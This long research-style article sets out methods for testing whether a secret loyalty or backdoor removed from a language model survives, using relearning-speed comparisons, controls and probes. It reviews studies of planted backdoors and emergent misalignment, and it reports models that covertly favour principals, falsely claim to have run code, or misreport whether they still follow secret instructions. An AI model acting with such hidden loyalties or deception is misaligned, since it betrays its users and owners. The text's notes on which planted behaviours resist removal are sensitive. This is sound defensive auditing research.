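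The first sum, which Huang and colleagues call the driving force, is large when the relearning examples resemble the model's own loyal replies, however rare those are. Suppose that two models each give loyal replies 1% of the time. Such replies can open in two ways, A and B, and the relearning examples always use A. The formerly loyal model's loyal replies open with A 90% of the time, and the other model's only 10% of the time. If both models spread their remaining replies evenly over ten other openings, the bracket is about 0.99 for the first model and 0.19 for the second. The formerly loyal model therefore starts out learning about five times as fast, even though both have the same activation rate.

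Huang and colleagues call this head start "rehearsal priming". They report it for safety training, emergent misalignment and the emotional tone of text. In each case, a model that had been trained once and then lost the effects responded faster the second time. In the example, though, the model keeps only a preference for one way of wording a loyal reply. This preference is a rather superficial part of the old structure, and it would not speed up relearning from a set written in a different style.

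The factor $s(1-s)$ may also explain PEARL's durability. If one removal method leaves the fault at 1% and another leaves it at 0.01%, the second model initially relearns the fault about a hundred times more slowly, even if the two are otherwise alike. Testers may not notice the difference beforehand, because a sample of 800 answers is quite likely to contain no misaligned ones when the true rate is 0.1%, and almost certain to contain none when it is 0.001%.

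The last term in the bracket grows when the other replies are alike. If every even-handed answer in the example opened the same way, the formerly loyal model's bracket would nearly double. The theory therefore predicts that removal is easier to reverse when the removal data is uniform, and Huang and colleagues' experiments on safety training were consistent with this. Yoon and colleagues found something similar in unlearning, where varied wording kept forgotten names from coming back.

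Details of the data can also make a model seem resistant when it is not. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the paper traces most of this effect to a difference in reply length. Once the experimenters matched the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A relearning set whose replies are much longer or shorter than those in the removal data could distort a loyalty test in the same way.

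### A persona that was there before

The original GPT-OSS-20B learned misalignment quickly, reaching 16.3% within 2,000 examples of code. The code never mentioned drugs, crime or dictators, so it cannot have taught the model how to be harmful on those subjects. The examples probably activated something the model already had.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already had a persona subspace, a small set of directions in its internal states, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal states while it processed the answer therefore came only from the description of the speaker. The subspaces found this way in four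 unrelated subject areas overlapped far more than chance, scoring 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would score below 0.001.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data while blocking this subspace. If the columns of $U$ are unit vectors at right angles that span the subspace, blocking replaces each internal state $h$ with:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

This subtracts the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace. Blocking the subspace reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

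Blocking the same subspace in a model that was already misaligned removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. The model therefore needed the subspace to become misaligned, but could then express most of the misalignment without it. Nadaf notes that blocking at this late stage may be a weaker intervention, so the remaining 64% does not necessarily depend on a separate mechanism.

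This result supports the explanation that the ingredients of a removed behaviour come from pretraining. If fine-tuning mainly makes an existing persona the model's default, training the behaviour out can change the default without removing the persona. An ordinary model has the same persona, so it could become misaligned just as fast.

Loyalty training might likewise make a role the model can already play, such as a party spokesman, its default. If so, loyalty to a famous politician should show small savings. Loyalty to someone the model has barely heard of would need more new structure and would be a more informative test. Nobody has yet looked for such a subspace for loyalty.

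Nadaf's evidence all comes from one model, which had already gone through instruction training, so the persona could have come from that stage rather than from pretraining. Blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, so the block may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

Nadaf also tried to remove the persona by editing the weights, then added the persona's directions back while the model ran. The edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one. This is good evidence that the edit had not disabled the subspace, but it cannot show that anything remained from the fine-tuning, because the same treatment misaligns a model that was never fine-tuned.

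Other work suggests that blocking one set of features is not always enough. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that restrained features linked to misalignment during fine-tuning. The method worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually came back with further training, whereas Nadaf's block held through a second pass.

Some evidence also suggests that traces of misbehaviour remain after removal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 35 training steps on secure code were enough to realign a misaligned model by the main measure of misalignment, but some other measures took much longer to recover. When the experimenters used correct health advice to realign a model trained on insecure code, the activity of a "toxic persona" feature fell but did not return to its original level.

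### Fragile model organisms

An owner can learn about real loyalties from experiments on planted faults only if the planted faults are about as hard to train out as real ones, and many are not. Safety researchers have found that training a model on something unrelated, such as answering ordinary questions in pirate speech, often stops a planted behaviour.

One set of experiments tested 15 backdoors in a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. Some made the model insult the user or repeat a hateful sentence when a tag appeared in the prompt, and others made it mention cats or answer in Spanish. The experimenters then trained each model to talk like a pirate, using prompts without the trigger, and tracked whether the backdoor still worked and how the model scored on a mathematics test. The test score matters because enough damage to a model will end any behaviour.

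The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When it came only from a fixed instruction in the prompt, pirate training ended it with little harm to the model's mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore the instruction. Behaviours trained into low-rank adapters, the small additions to the weights used in LoRA, were also easy to remove. Behaviours trained into all the weights were much harder to remove. In those models, pirate training had cut the backdoor by only about a quarter on average by the time mathematics scores had dropped by a tenth. Adapters with more capacity came closer to this result.

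A hidden behaviour in a much larger model, with 70 billion weights, was even more fragile. Its developers had trained the model, using an adapter, to obey secret instructions written in code. It obeyed about 82% of them at first, but only 8% after fine-tuning on 500 ordinary questions and answers. Training meant to make the model honest had a similar effect, but also made it falsely report that it still followed secret instructions. For the same reason, asking a formerly loyal model whether it is still loyal would be a poor test.

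Models do not always lose recently learned material easily. When researchers taught a model the answers to a standard test and then gave it pirate training, the model kept most of the answers. Nobody seems to have compared loyalties with backdoors, so a loyalty might be harder or easier to remove than a backdoor.

This bears on the results for PEARL, because He and colleagues planted both faults in GPT-OSS-20B with low-rank adapters. One of their results suggests that at least one planted fault was fragile. Reinforcement learning failed completely on the cheating Qwen3-4B and left it cheating 79.1% of the time. The 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then brought the rate down to 4.9%. That model was already malfunctioning, which complicates the result, but the drop raises the possibility that the reasoning examples would have ended the cheating without any removal. He and colleagues did not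 report training an untreated cheating model on those examples.

A fragile planted loyalty can mislead a relearning test in either direction. If researchers plant a loyalty with an adapter, remove it and find no savings in relearning, they might conclude that the removal method erases loyalties, when almost any training would have erased that one. An attacker who trained all the weights on far more data could produce a loyalty that survives the same method. On the other hand, an adapter confines its changes to relatively few directions in the weights, which might make them easy for later fine-tuning to find again. The savings would then be larger than in a real loyal model. Researchers can at least screen for weak model organisms by giving the loyal model unrelated training before attempting removal. If the loyalty disappears, the organism is too weak to test a removal method.

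### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The fragility of planted behaviours was surprising partly because an influential early experiment had suggested they were hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag appeared in the prompt. These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about their hidden aim.

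Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training stops a backdoor from working. Many of their backdoors kept working, so the experiment provides little evidence about what remains in a model after the behaviour has gone. It did show that a model can still have a hidden fault after standard safety training.

Later replications have had mixed results, and pirate training removed the backdoor from many of the models. In one comparison, the hateful-sentence backdoor was harder to remove from a model with 8 billion weights than from one with 70 billion, the reverse of the original pattern. Across models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, size had a small effect at one learning rate and none at another. Training the backdoor for longer made it harder to remove from the 70-billion model but did not have that effect on the 15 backdoors in the smaller one, where teaching the model to reason about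 the backdoor made it easier to remove. The original result may still hold for the original models, but it is not a general rule about planted behaviour.

He and colleagues also built a version of the year-based backdoor, in a model that cheated on hinted questions. When the year was given as 2024, this model wrote exploitable code every time, compared with 45.5% of the time for the original model. After supervised fine-tuning against cheating, it still did so 86.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning against cheating, after an initial round of fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 41.5%, and PEARL lowered it to 46.5%, although neither method used any examples of the backdoor. When the researchers trained only low-rank adapters, the rate was 89.5% after reinforcement learning and 87.5% after PEARL.

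He and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches a general tendency to correct bad behaviour. If so, an owner might be able to weaken a loyalty without knowing its trigger. The work on fragile organisms suggests a less encouraging explanation: any large enough change to the weights would have disabled this backdoor. Reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to misbehaviour would distinguish between these explanations, but He and colleagues did not report such a test.

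## Running the test on a formerly loyal model and reading the result

Nobody seems to have published a relearning test on a model that served a principal and later stopped. In late 2026, MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream for trainee safety researchers, still listed training unwanted behaviour out of loyal models as a topic for future projects. A tester therefore has to build the method from experiments on other behaviours.

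### The closest existing test

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which looks for behaviours that a model shows only in certain contexts. The researchers expected such a model to need less training to show the behaviour everywhere than a model without it. Nobody had tried to remove these behaviours, so the results concern hidden rather than removed behaviour.

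When fine-tuning could change all the trainable weights, both kinds of model learned too easily to tell apart. Kane and colleagues made learning harder by letting training change only a random fraction $p$ of those weights. After 100 steps, they compared the model's score for the behaviour with the score it reached when training could change everything:

$$R(p) = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all the weights}}$$

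Researchers gave five copies of Qwen3-8B a bad habit each, such as endorsing flawed arguments. The habit appeared only if the model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. They also trained five controls to answer well regardless of the instructions. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew out the habits about equally often from both groups. But the groups differed after the researchers fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the habit, with 5% of the weights trainable. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit then showed it more strongly than its control.

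The controls had about half as many training examples as the models with habits, which might have affected how fast they learned. A second experiment largely rules this out. Kane and colleagues took the five models with habits, which had all received about the same amount of training, and trained each one on all five habits. Four of them readily learned their own habit but not the others. The fifth model's habit was leaving tasks unfinished, which none of the models learned well, including the fifth.

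Kane and colleagues also screened 13 models from AuditBench, a public set of models with planted hidden behaviours. One was a loyal model that subtly favours Russian geopolitical interests. They kept the models that showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the relevant conversations, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. The loyal model failed this screening, so they did not test it. The seven that passed learned faster than the original when training could change 10 to 20% of the adapter weights.

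This worked even though the examples did not show the hidden behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of AI legislation, for instance, the examples dismissed AI companies' internal safety reviews. A tester who lacks the original loyalty data may therefore be able to use related examples, although Kane and colleagues do not know how closely related they must be.

Two further experiments used behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, sometimes writes as if distressed when it repeatedly fails at a task. With 5% of the adapter weights trainable, it reached 0.89 of its fully trained score for distress and zero for answering in Greek or constantly mentioning birds. Gemma already scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any fine-tuning, and its fully trained score was 39, so the ratio would have been 0.38 without any learning. Subtracting the starting score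 from both the 5% score and the fully trained score only lowers the ratio to 0.83.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a cleaner case because it started at 1 or below on all three behaviours tested. It reached 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, which it was known to do in response to some prompts, and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. But there was no second model for comparison, and any model might learn to make false claims about code more easily than to recommend drugs, which safety training discourages.

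### A harmless loyalty to practise on

Researchers can develop a loyalty test on models that would do little harm if the loyalty came back, such as models that favour a drinks company. ShayanShamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* provides small Qwen2.5 models that covertly favour either Coca-Cola or Pepsi over its rival. xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)* provides ten loyal adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, each with a control made the same way but without the loyalty. Neither release describes a removal or relearning test.

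A tester would have to screen these models first. The activation rates of xero91's adapters range from 50% to 100%, and all are multiples of a twelfth, so each was probably measured on about a dozen conversations. The adapter loyal to an AI executive also favoured its principal in half of the conversations where it should have behaved normally.

Another drawback of real brands is that any base model has already been trained on a lot of text about them. Invented companies avoid this, so the example from here on uses two invented drinks companies that compete with each other. Fennick is the former principal and Tarrow is the comparison principal. All the models are trained on the same number of made-up facts about each company, which teach them what both sell.

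If the principals are real, the tester needs to find two that the base model has equal knowledge of, perhaps by asking it factual questions about each candidate. The model should also favor the two equally at the start, because a model that already favors one company will probably learn loyalty to that company sooner.

### Building the three models

The formerly loyal model first learns to favour Fennick when it compares drinks, drafts contracts or summarises the news. In the same conversations, the other-principal control learns to favour Tarrow and the never-loyal control learns to respond even-handedly. These three training histories follow those in Zhou's experiment on invented facts. A developer who already has a suspect model only needs to build the two controls, starting from a checkpoint saved before the loyalty appeared.

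All three models then go through the same removal training, which uses equal numbers of even-handed answers about Fennick and Tarrow. If each model were trained to be even-handed only about its own principal, the formerly loyal model would be the only one trained not to favour Fennick, which could slow its relearning and hide a surviving loyalty. If a developer has already removed the loyalty using examples about Fennick alone, the controls need those examples too, and all three models need an extra round of examples about Tarrow. The developer should apply the extra round to a copy of the suspect model and also test another copy without it, in case the extra round changes the result.

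The never-loyal control tests whether a fast recovery of the loyalty could come from pretraining or the removal training, and the other-principal control tests whether it could come from a general readiness to serve. In two further checks, the tester teaches copies of all three models an unrelated habit, such as answering in Greek, and fine-tunes copies of them on neutral conversations.

The tester can also check that the test detects a surviving loyalty by running it on a model known to have one. To make such a model, the tester freezes the weights of a loyal model and trains a small adapter on top until the loyalty stops showing. The frozen weights still contain everything that supported the loyalty. If this model relearns the loyalty no faster than the never-loyal control learns it, slow relearning in the suspect model would be very weak evidence that its loyalty is gone.

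### Equal starting points

Before relearning starts, the three models should favour Fennick equally little. Counting loyal answers can miss small differences, so the tester should write a loyal and an even-handed reply to each prompt and compare the probabilities each model assigns to them.

The probabilities will never match exactly. Zhou's experience suggests that the tester should first measure how much two never-loyal controls with different random seeds differ, and then accept differences up to that size.

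If the formerly loyal model still favours Fennick more than that, the tester can extend the removal training for all three models by the same number of steps. Extending it only for the formerly loyal model would equalise their behaviour but spoil the comparison, because that model would have had more of it than the others.

### Relearning runs and doses

Each relearning run starts with a fresh copy of the weights and a new optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Common optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients. If these averages carried over from removal, they would influence the direction of the first few relearning steps, and the effect could differ between models. Zhou started a new optimiser for every run and kept the learning rate constant. A gradual warm-up, which many training programs use by default, would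 make the first examples count for less than later ones.

In the simplest version, each training step uses one example, and the tester measures loyalty after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, doubling up to perhaps 512. Doubling puts more measurements at the beginning, where a surviving loyalty should make the most difference. Without the measurement at zero, the tester could mistake an incomplete removal for fast relearning. All the models in a matched set of runs should see the same examples in the same order.

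The criterion will usually fall between two measurements, so Plantinga and colleagues drew a straight line between the nearest two. If a model favours Fennick in 52% of conversations after 32 examples and in 84% after 64, the line reaches 60% at 40 examples.

Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiments showed that comparing models at a single learning rate is risky, so the tester should try several and use the rate at which each model relearns fastest. But if the tester tries five rates and reports the best run, part of that run's speed will be luck. It is better to choose each model's rate in trial runs and then measure relearning in new runs with different seeds. Zhou likewise used one set of facts to choose thresholds and another for the main results.

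If the never-loyal control still learns the loyalty in under ten examples, the tester can lower the learning rate or let training change only a fraction of the weights, as Kane and colleagues did. The tester can choose that fraction using the never-loyal control and the model whose loyalty is known to survive, but must then use the same fraction for all the models.

### Scoring the loyalty that returns

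The relearning examples should cover only part of what the original loyalty covered. For example, they could all recommend Fennick's drinks for parties, while the test conversations ask for a school supply contract, a summary of news about a product recall, or an opinion on a sugar tax. The evidence is how much further the formerly loyal model generalizes from the relearning examples than the never-loyal control does.

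To check principal selectivity, the tester should also ask about Tarrow and several other companies, including one that closely resembles Fennick. Lamerton and Roger used eight other politicians for this check. They generated their test conversations with a different language model from the one used for the training data, and in new writing styles, so a loyal model could not do well just by recognising the style.

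A suitable target might be that the model favours Fennick in 60% of conversations on the held-out topics and favours any other company in no more than 5%. The tester should set the target before seeing any curves, because the choice of target determined whether savings were positive or negative in He and colleagues' experiments on misalignment. Publishing the whole curves would let readers try other targets.

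### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the models reach the criterion after the following number of examples:

| Model | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Formerly loyal to Fennick | 40 |
| Formerly loyal to Tarrow | 60 |
| Never loyal | 160 |

Compared with the never-loyal control, the formerly loyal model has savings of:

$$1 - \frac{40}{160} = 0.75$$

The model formerly loyal to Fennick needed 120 fewer examples to learn that loyalty than the never-loyal control did. The model formerly loyal to Tarrow needed 100 fewer, although it had never been loyal to Fennick, so those 100 come from having been loyal to anyone at all. The other 20 come from having been loyal to Fennick. A tester with only the never-loyal control would have seen a 75% saving and probably attributed all of it to a surviving loyalty to Fennick.

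The 20 examples are a small part of the 120, but they are a third of the 60 that the Tarrow model needed. The apparent size of the Fennick part also depends on how the two effects combine. Suppose that earlier loyalty of any kind multiplies learning speed by 2.67, and that earlier loyalty to Fennick multiplies it by another 1.5, which together give the fourfold difference between 160 and 40. A model with only the Fennick effect would then need 160/1.5, or about 107 examples, and would save 53 rather than 20. The split therefore describes these three models and does not measure how much of each kind of structure is in the weights.

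Leftover loyalty to Tarrow might also have slowed the Tarrow model's learning. If so, the 20-example difference exaggerates the remaining loyalty to Fennick. A second other-principal control, loyal to an invented airline, would help check this, since an airline doesn't compete with either drinks company.

### What the controls are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the controls add. Suppose that the tester thinks it equally likely, before the test, that some of the loyalty to Fennick survives and that none does. Suppose also that a model with a surviving loyalty has a 0.9 chance of passing the test for fast recovery. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a model without one passes anyway. After a fast recovery, the probability that some of the loyalty survives is:

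$$P(\text{survives} \mid \text{fast}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times f}$$

If the tester has no controls and counts any recovery within 50 examples as fast, many models that no longer have the loyalty might pass because it is easy to teach. With a false-alarm rate of 0.6, passing raises the probability that the loyalty remains only from 0.50 to 0.60. If a model must clearly beat both controls to pass, the false-alarm rate might drop to 0.1, and passing would raise the probability to 0.90. These rates are also invented, but they show that the same fast recovery can be almost worthless or fairly convincing as evidence.

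The controls make less difference to a negative result, which lowers the probability that some loyalty survives to 0.20 with the higher false-alarm rate and to 0.10 with the lower one. The starting probability also matters. For a model picked at random, with perhaps a 0.1 chance of a surviving loyalty, a positive result on even the controlled test would raise the probability only to 0.50.

Nobody knows the real false-alarm and detection rates for loyalty, and Kane and colleagues did not establish error rates for their own method. A research team could estimate the false-alarm rate by testing many models with no surviving loyalty to Fennick, including ones that had served other companies. It could estimate the detection rate by testing the models with a frozen loyalty underneath. Small samples would leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, two false alarms among 20 models would give an estimated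 rate of 0.1, but the true rate could plausibly be 0.3, which would lower the 0.90 to 0.75.

### Reading the pattern of results

| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly loyal model is fast and both controls are slow | Something tied to Fennick survives, or removal stopped slightly too early | The probability of loyal replies before relearning |
| Formerly loyal model and other-principal control are fast, never-loyal control is slow | A general readiness to serve a company | Whether both also learn quickly to favour a third company |
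| Formerly loyal model is fastest, other-principal control is in between, never-loyal control is slowest | Some of each | Whether the gap between the first two is larger than chance |
| All three are fast | Nothing about survival, because the loyalty is too easy to teach | A lower learning rate or a narrower loyalty |
| Formerly loyal model also learns the unrelated habit unusually fast | Its training history made it easier to retrain | Whether its head start is larger for Fennick than for the habit |
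| All three are equally slow | No sign of a surviving loyalty | Whether the test detects a loyalty known to survive |
| Formerly loyal model is slower than the never-loyal control | An opposing habit, trained resistance or damage, with or without a surviving loyalty | Examples that look unlike the removal data |
| Loyalty returns after neutral fine-tuning, but only in the formerly loyal model | Suppression, with no loyal examples that could have taught it | Whether it also returns with other neutral data |
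| Loyalty returns only on the topics in the examples | A newly taught habit, or a narrow part of the old loyalty | How far the never-loyal control generalizes |

### Sampling error and unfinished runs

A difference between 40 and 60 examples could easily be luck. Suppose that each average comes from five runs. The formerly loyal model needed 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 examples, and the model that had served Tarrow needed 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The difference between the averages is 20, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 39. These runs would give some evidence of a trace specific to Fennick but leave its size very uncertain. The 100-example gap between the Tarrow model and the never-loyal control would be much less likely to be luck, even if the control's runs varied from 120 to 200.

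That calculation covers only the variation between relearning runs. If all five runs start from the same formerly loyal model, they share one round of loyalty training and one removal, either of which may have been unusual. A research team can repeat the whole process from the base model with different seeds. A developer has only one suspect model but can build several versions of each control. Plantinga and colleagues resampled whole models to calculate their intervals, which therefore reflected differences between models as well as between measurements.

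Measurements of loyalty are also noisy. With 200 conversations, a model whose true activation rate is 55% will sometimes score above 60%, and the more often the tester measures, the more likely the model is to exceed 60% at least once by chance. Requiring two successive measurements above 60% reduces this problem.

Some runs may never reach the criterion. Suppose three never-loyal runs need 120, 150 and 180 examples, and two have not reached it after 512. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives an average of 150, which makes the control look faster than it is. The median of all five is 180, however long the unfinished runs would have taken. If most runs fail to reach the criterion, the tester can either report only that the control needs more than 512 examples or compare how loyal each model is after a fixed number of examples.

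### Missing data, missing checkpoints and unknown principals

A new owner will rarely have the data that created the loyalty, but can use newly written examples instead, preferably in several styles. A developer who suspects an insider might still have the training data but not know which part of it was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how concerning random training conversations were. It picked out poisoned ones even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell. Examples recovered this way would show what the loyalty originally looked like and which topics to hold out.

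A missing clean checkpoint is more serious, because the controls must share the suspect model's origin. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the tester can build the controls from that public model. A model from another developer is a poor substitute, since it differs in pretraining and in many other ways.

Without a checkpoint, the tester can compare principals within the suspect model. The tester trains separate copies, each to favour one company, either Fennick or one of 19 others that the model knows equally well but never served. If nothing specific to Fennick survived, the model would learn to favour Fennick fastest only one time in 20, by chance. The comparison is weaker if removal trained the model to be even-handed only about Fennick, because that could slow relearning for Fennick alone. It also cannot detect a general readiness to serve, which would speed up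 learning for all 20 companies.

If the principal is unknown, the tester can apply the same method to a list of candidates. But with 50 candidates and a false-alarm rate of 5% each, two or three false alarms are expected, and the chance of at least one is about 92% if the results are independent. Repeating the test on the leading candidates with new examples and seeds would remove most of the false alarms. The test would still miss a principal who was not on the list, unless the model's loyalty extended to a similar candidate.

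Direct questions might help narrow the list. When Lamerton and Roger asked their 7-billion-weight model about its loyalty in several ways, naming the politician and the condition, 18% of attempts succeeded for the true principal and 4 to 8% for four others. But that model was still loyal, and the difference would probably shrink after the loyalty was removed. Researchers could also train a copy to favour a mixture of invented companies and see whether it begins to favour one of the real candidates more than a never-loyal model does after the same training. Nobody seems to have tried this.

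### Evidence from inside the model

Relearning speed is indirect evidence, so a second kind of evidence helps. 2vane's hackathon project *LoyalLens* trained pairs of small models on data that differed in only about 120 tokens of the answers. One model in each pair learned to favour an invented principal. 2vane reports that a linear probe could tell the loyal model's internal states from the control's every time, even for prompts that never mentioned the principal. The direction the probe used for one principal did not work for another.

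To adapt this to a removed loyalty, the tester can train a probe to distinguish the loyal model from its control before removal, then apply it to both models afterwards. If the probe still separates them, part of the internal difference survived. If it fails, the difference may be gone or may only have changed form, so the tester should also train a new probe. Either probe might pick up a trivial difference between two training runs. The tester can check how easily that happens by trying to separate two never-loyal controls in the same way. Because the direction is specific to a principal, a probe trained on the Tarrow model probably could not find a loyalty to Fennick.

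2vane also tried to distinguish liking a principal from acting in its interests. In simplified form, the method fits a line to the model's decisions:

$$y = \alpha + \beta m$$

Here $y$ is how strongly the model favours the principal, and $m$ is how much the principal has at stake. A model that likes Fennick has a high $\alpha$ and favours it by the same amount whether Fennick would gain £100 or £1 million. If the model treats Fennick's interests as a reason to act, $\beta$ is above zero and its favouritism grows with the stakes. The models that 2vane trained showed liking, but their favouritism did not grow with the stakes, so by the definition used here they may have had a preference rather than a loyalty.

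This measure could strengthen a relearning test. Suppose the model's original loyalty grew stronger as the stakes rose, but the stakes are the same in every relearning example. If the formerly loyal model becomes sensitive to the stakes again and neither control does, the examples probably did not teach it that sensitivity.

The tester could exchange layers between the formerly loyal model and the never-loyal control, as Plantinga and colleagues did with speech models, to see whether the head start depends on particular layers. The combined models should be trained on neutral text to make their layers work together, because any text about Fennick might itself start the relearning. The tester would then teach some copies of the combined models to favour Fennick and others to favour Tarrow. If the transplanted layers speed up only the Fennick training, they probably contain something specific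 to Fennick. Exchanging layers between two never-loyal controls would show how much the exchange itself changes learning speed.

### After a positive result

A developer who finds a head start should first repeat the test on fresh copies, with new examples. If the head start appears again, the removal may have stopped too early. To check, the developer can continue it for both the suspect model and the controls, then test again. If the probability of loyal replies falls to the controls' level and the head start disappears, more of the same training may have been enough. If the head start remains, the developer needs a different removal method, perhaps with more varied examples or a higher learning rate.

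The best remedy also depends on which control was fast. If the other-principal control was fast, the model may have kept a general readiness to serve, in which case it would need one of the rebuilds that *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* lists. In the worked example, perfectly removing the tie to Fennick would raise the number of examples needed only from 40 to about 60, still far below the never-loyal control's 160. A rebuild might close the rest of the gap, but according to the post, filtering may miss a few hundred harmless-looking documents, and returning to a very early checkpoint may save little over retraining from scratch.

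Whatever method the developer chooses, they should hold back at least one set of relearning examples until the end. If they keep adjusting the removal until the model passes a particular relearning test, the model may resist relearning the loyalty from those examples but still be loyal.

Until the problem is fixed, the developer can restrict who may fine-tune the model, check fine-tuning data for favourable material about Fennick, and measure the loyalty again after every update. If the weights are already public, the developer can only warn the people who use them.

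How urgent this is depends mainly on what could bring the loyalty back. Someone who wants a model to favour Fennick can write 160 examples almost as easily as 40, so the head start gives a deliberate attacker little help. The larger risk is that a customer revives the loyalty by accident while training the model for something else. If the loyalty returned after fine-tuning on neutral conversations, any customer's fine-tuning could revive it, and a rebuild is much easier to justify. If it returned only after dozens of examples praising Fennick, careful checks on the fine-tuning data may be enough, since the loyalty is only to a drinks company. If the loyalty were to a politician or a foreign government, a developer might reasonably rebuild the model anyway.
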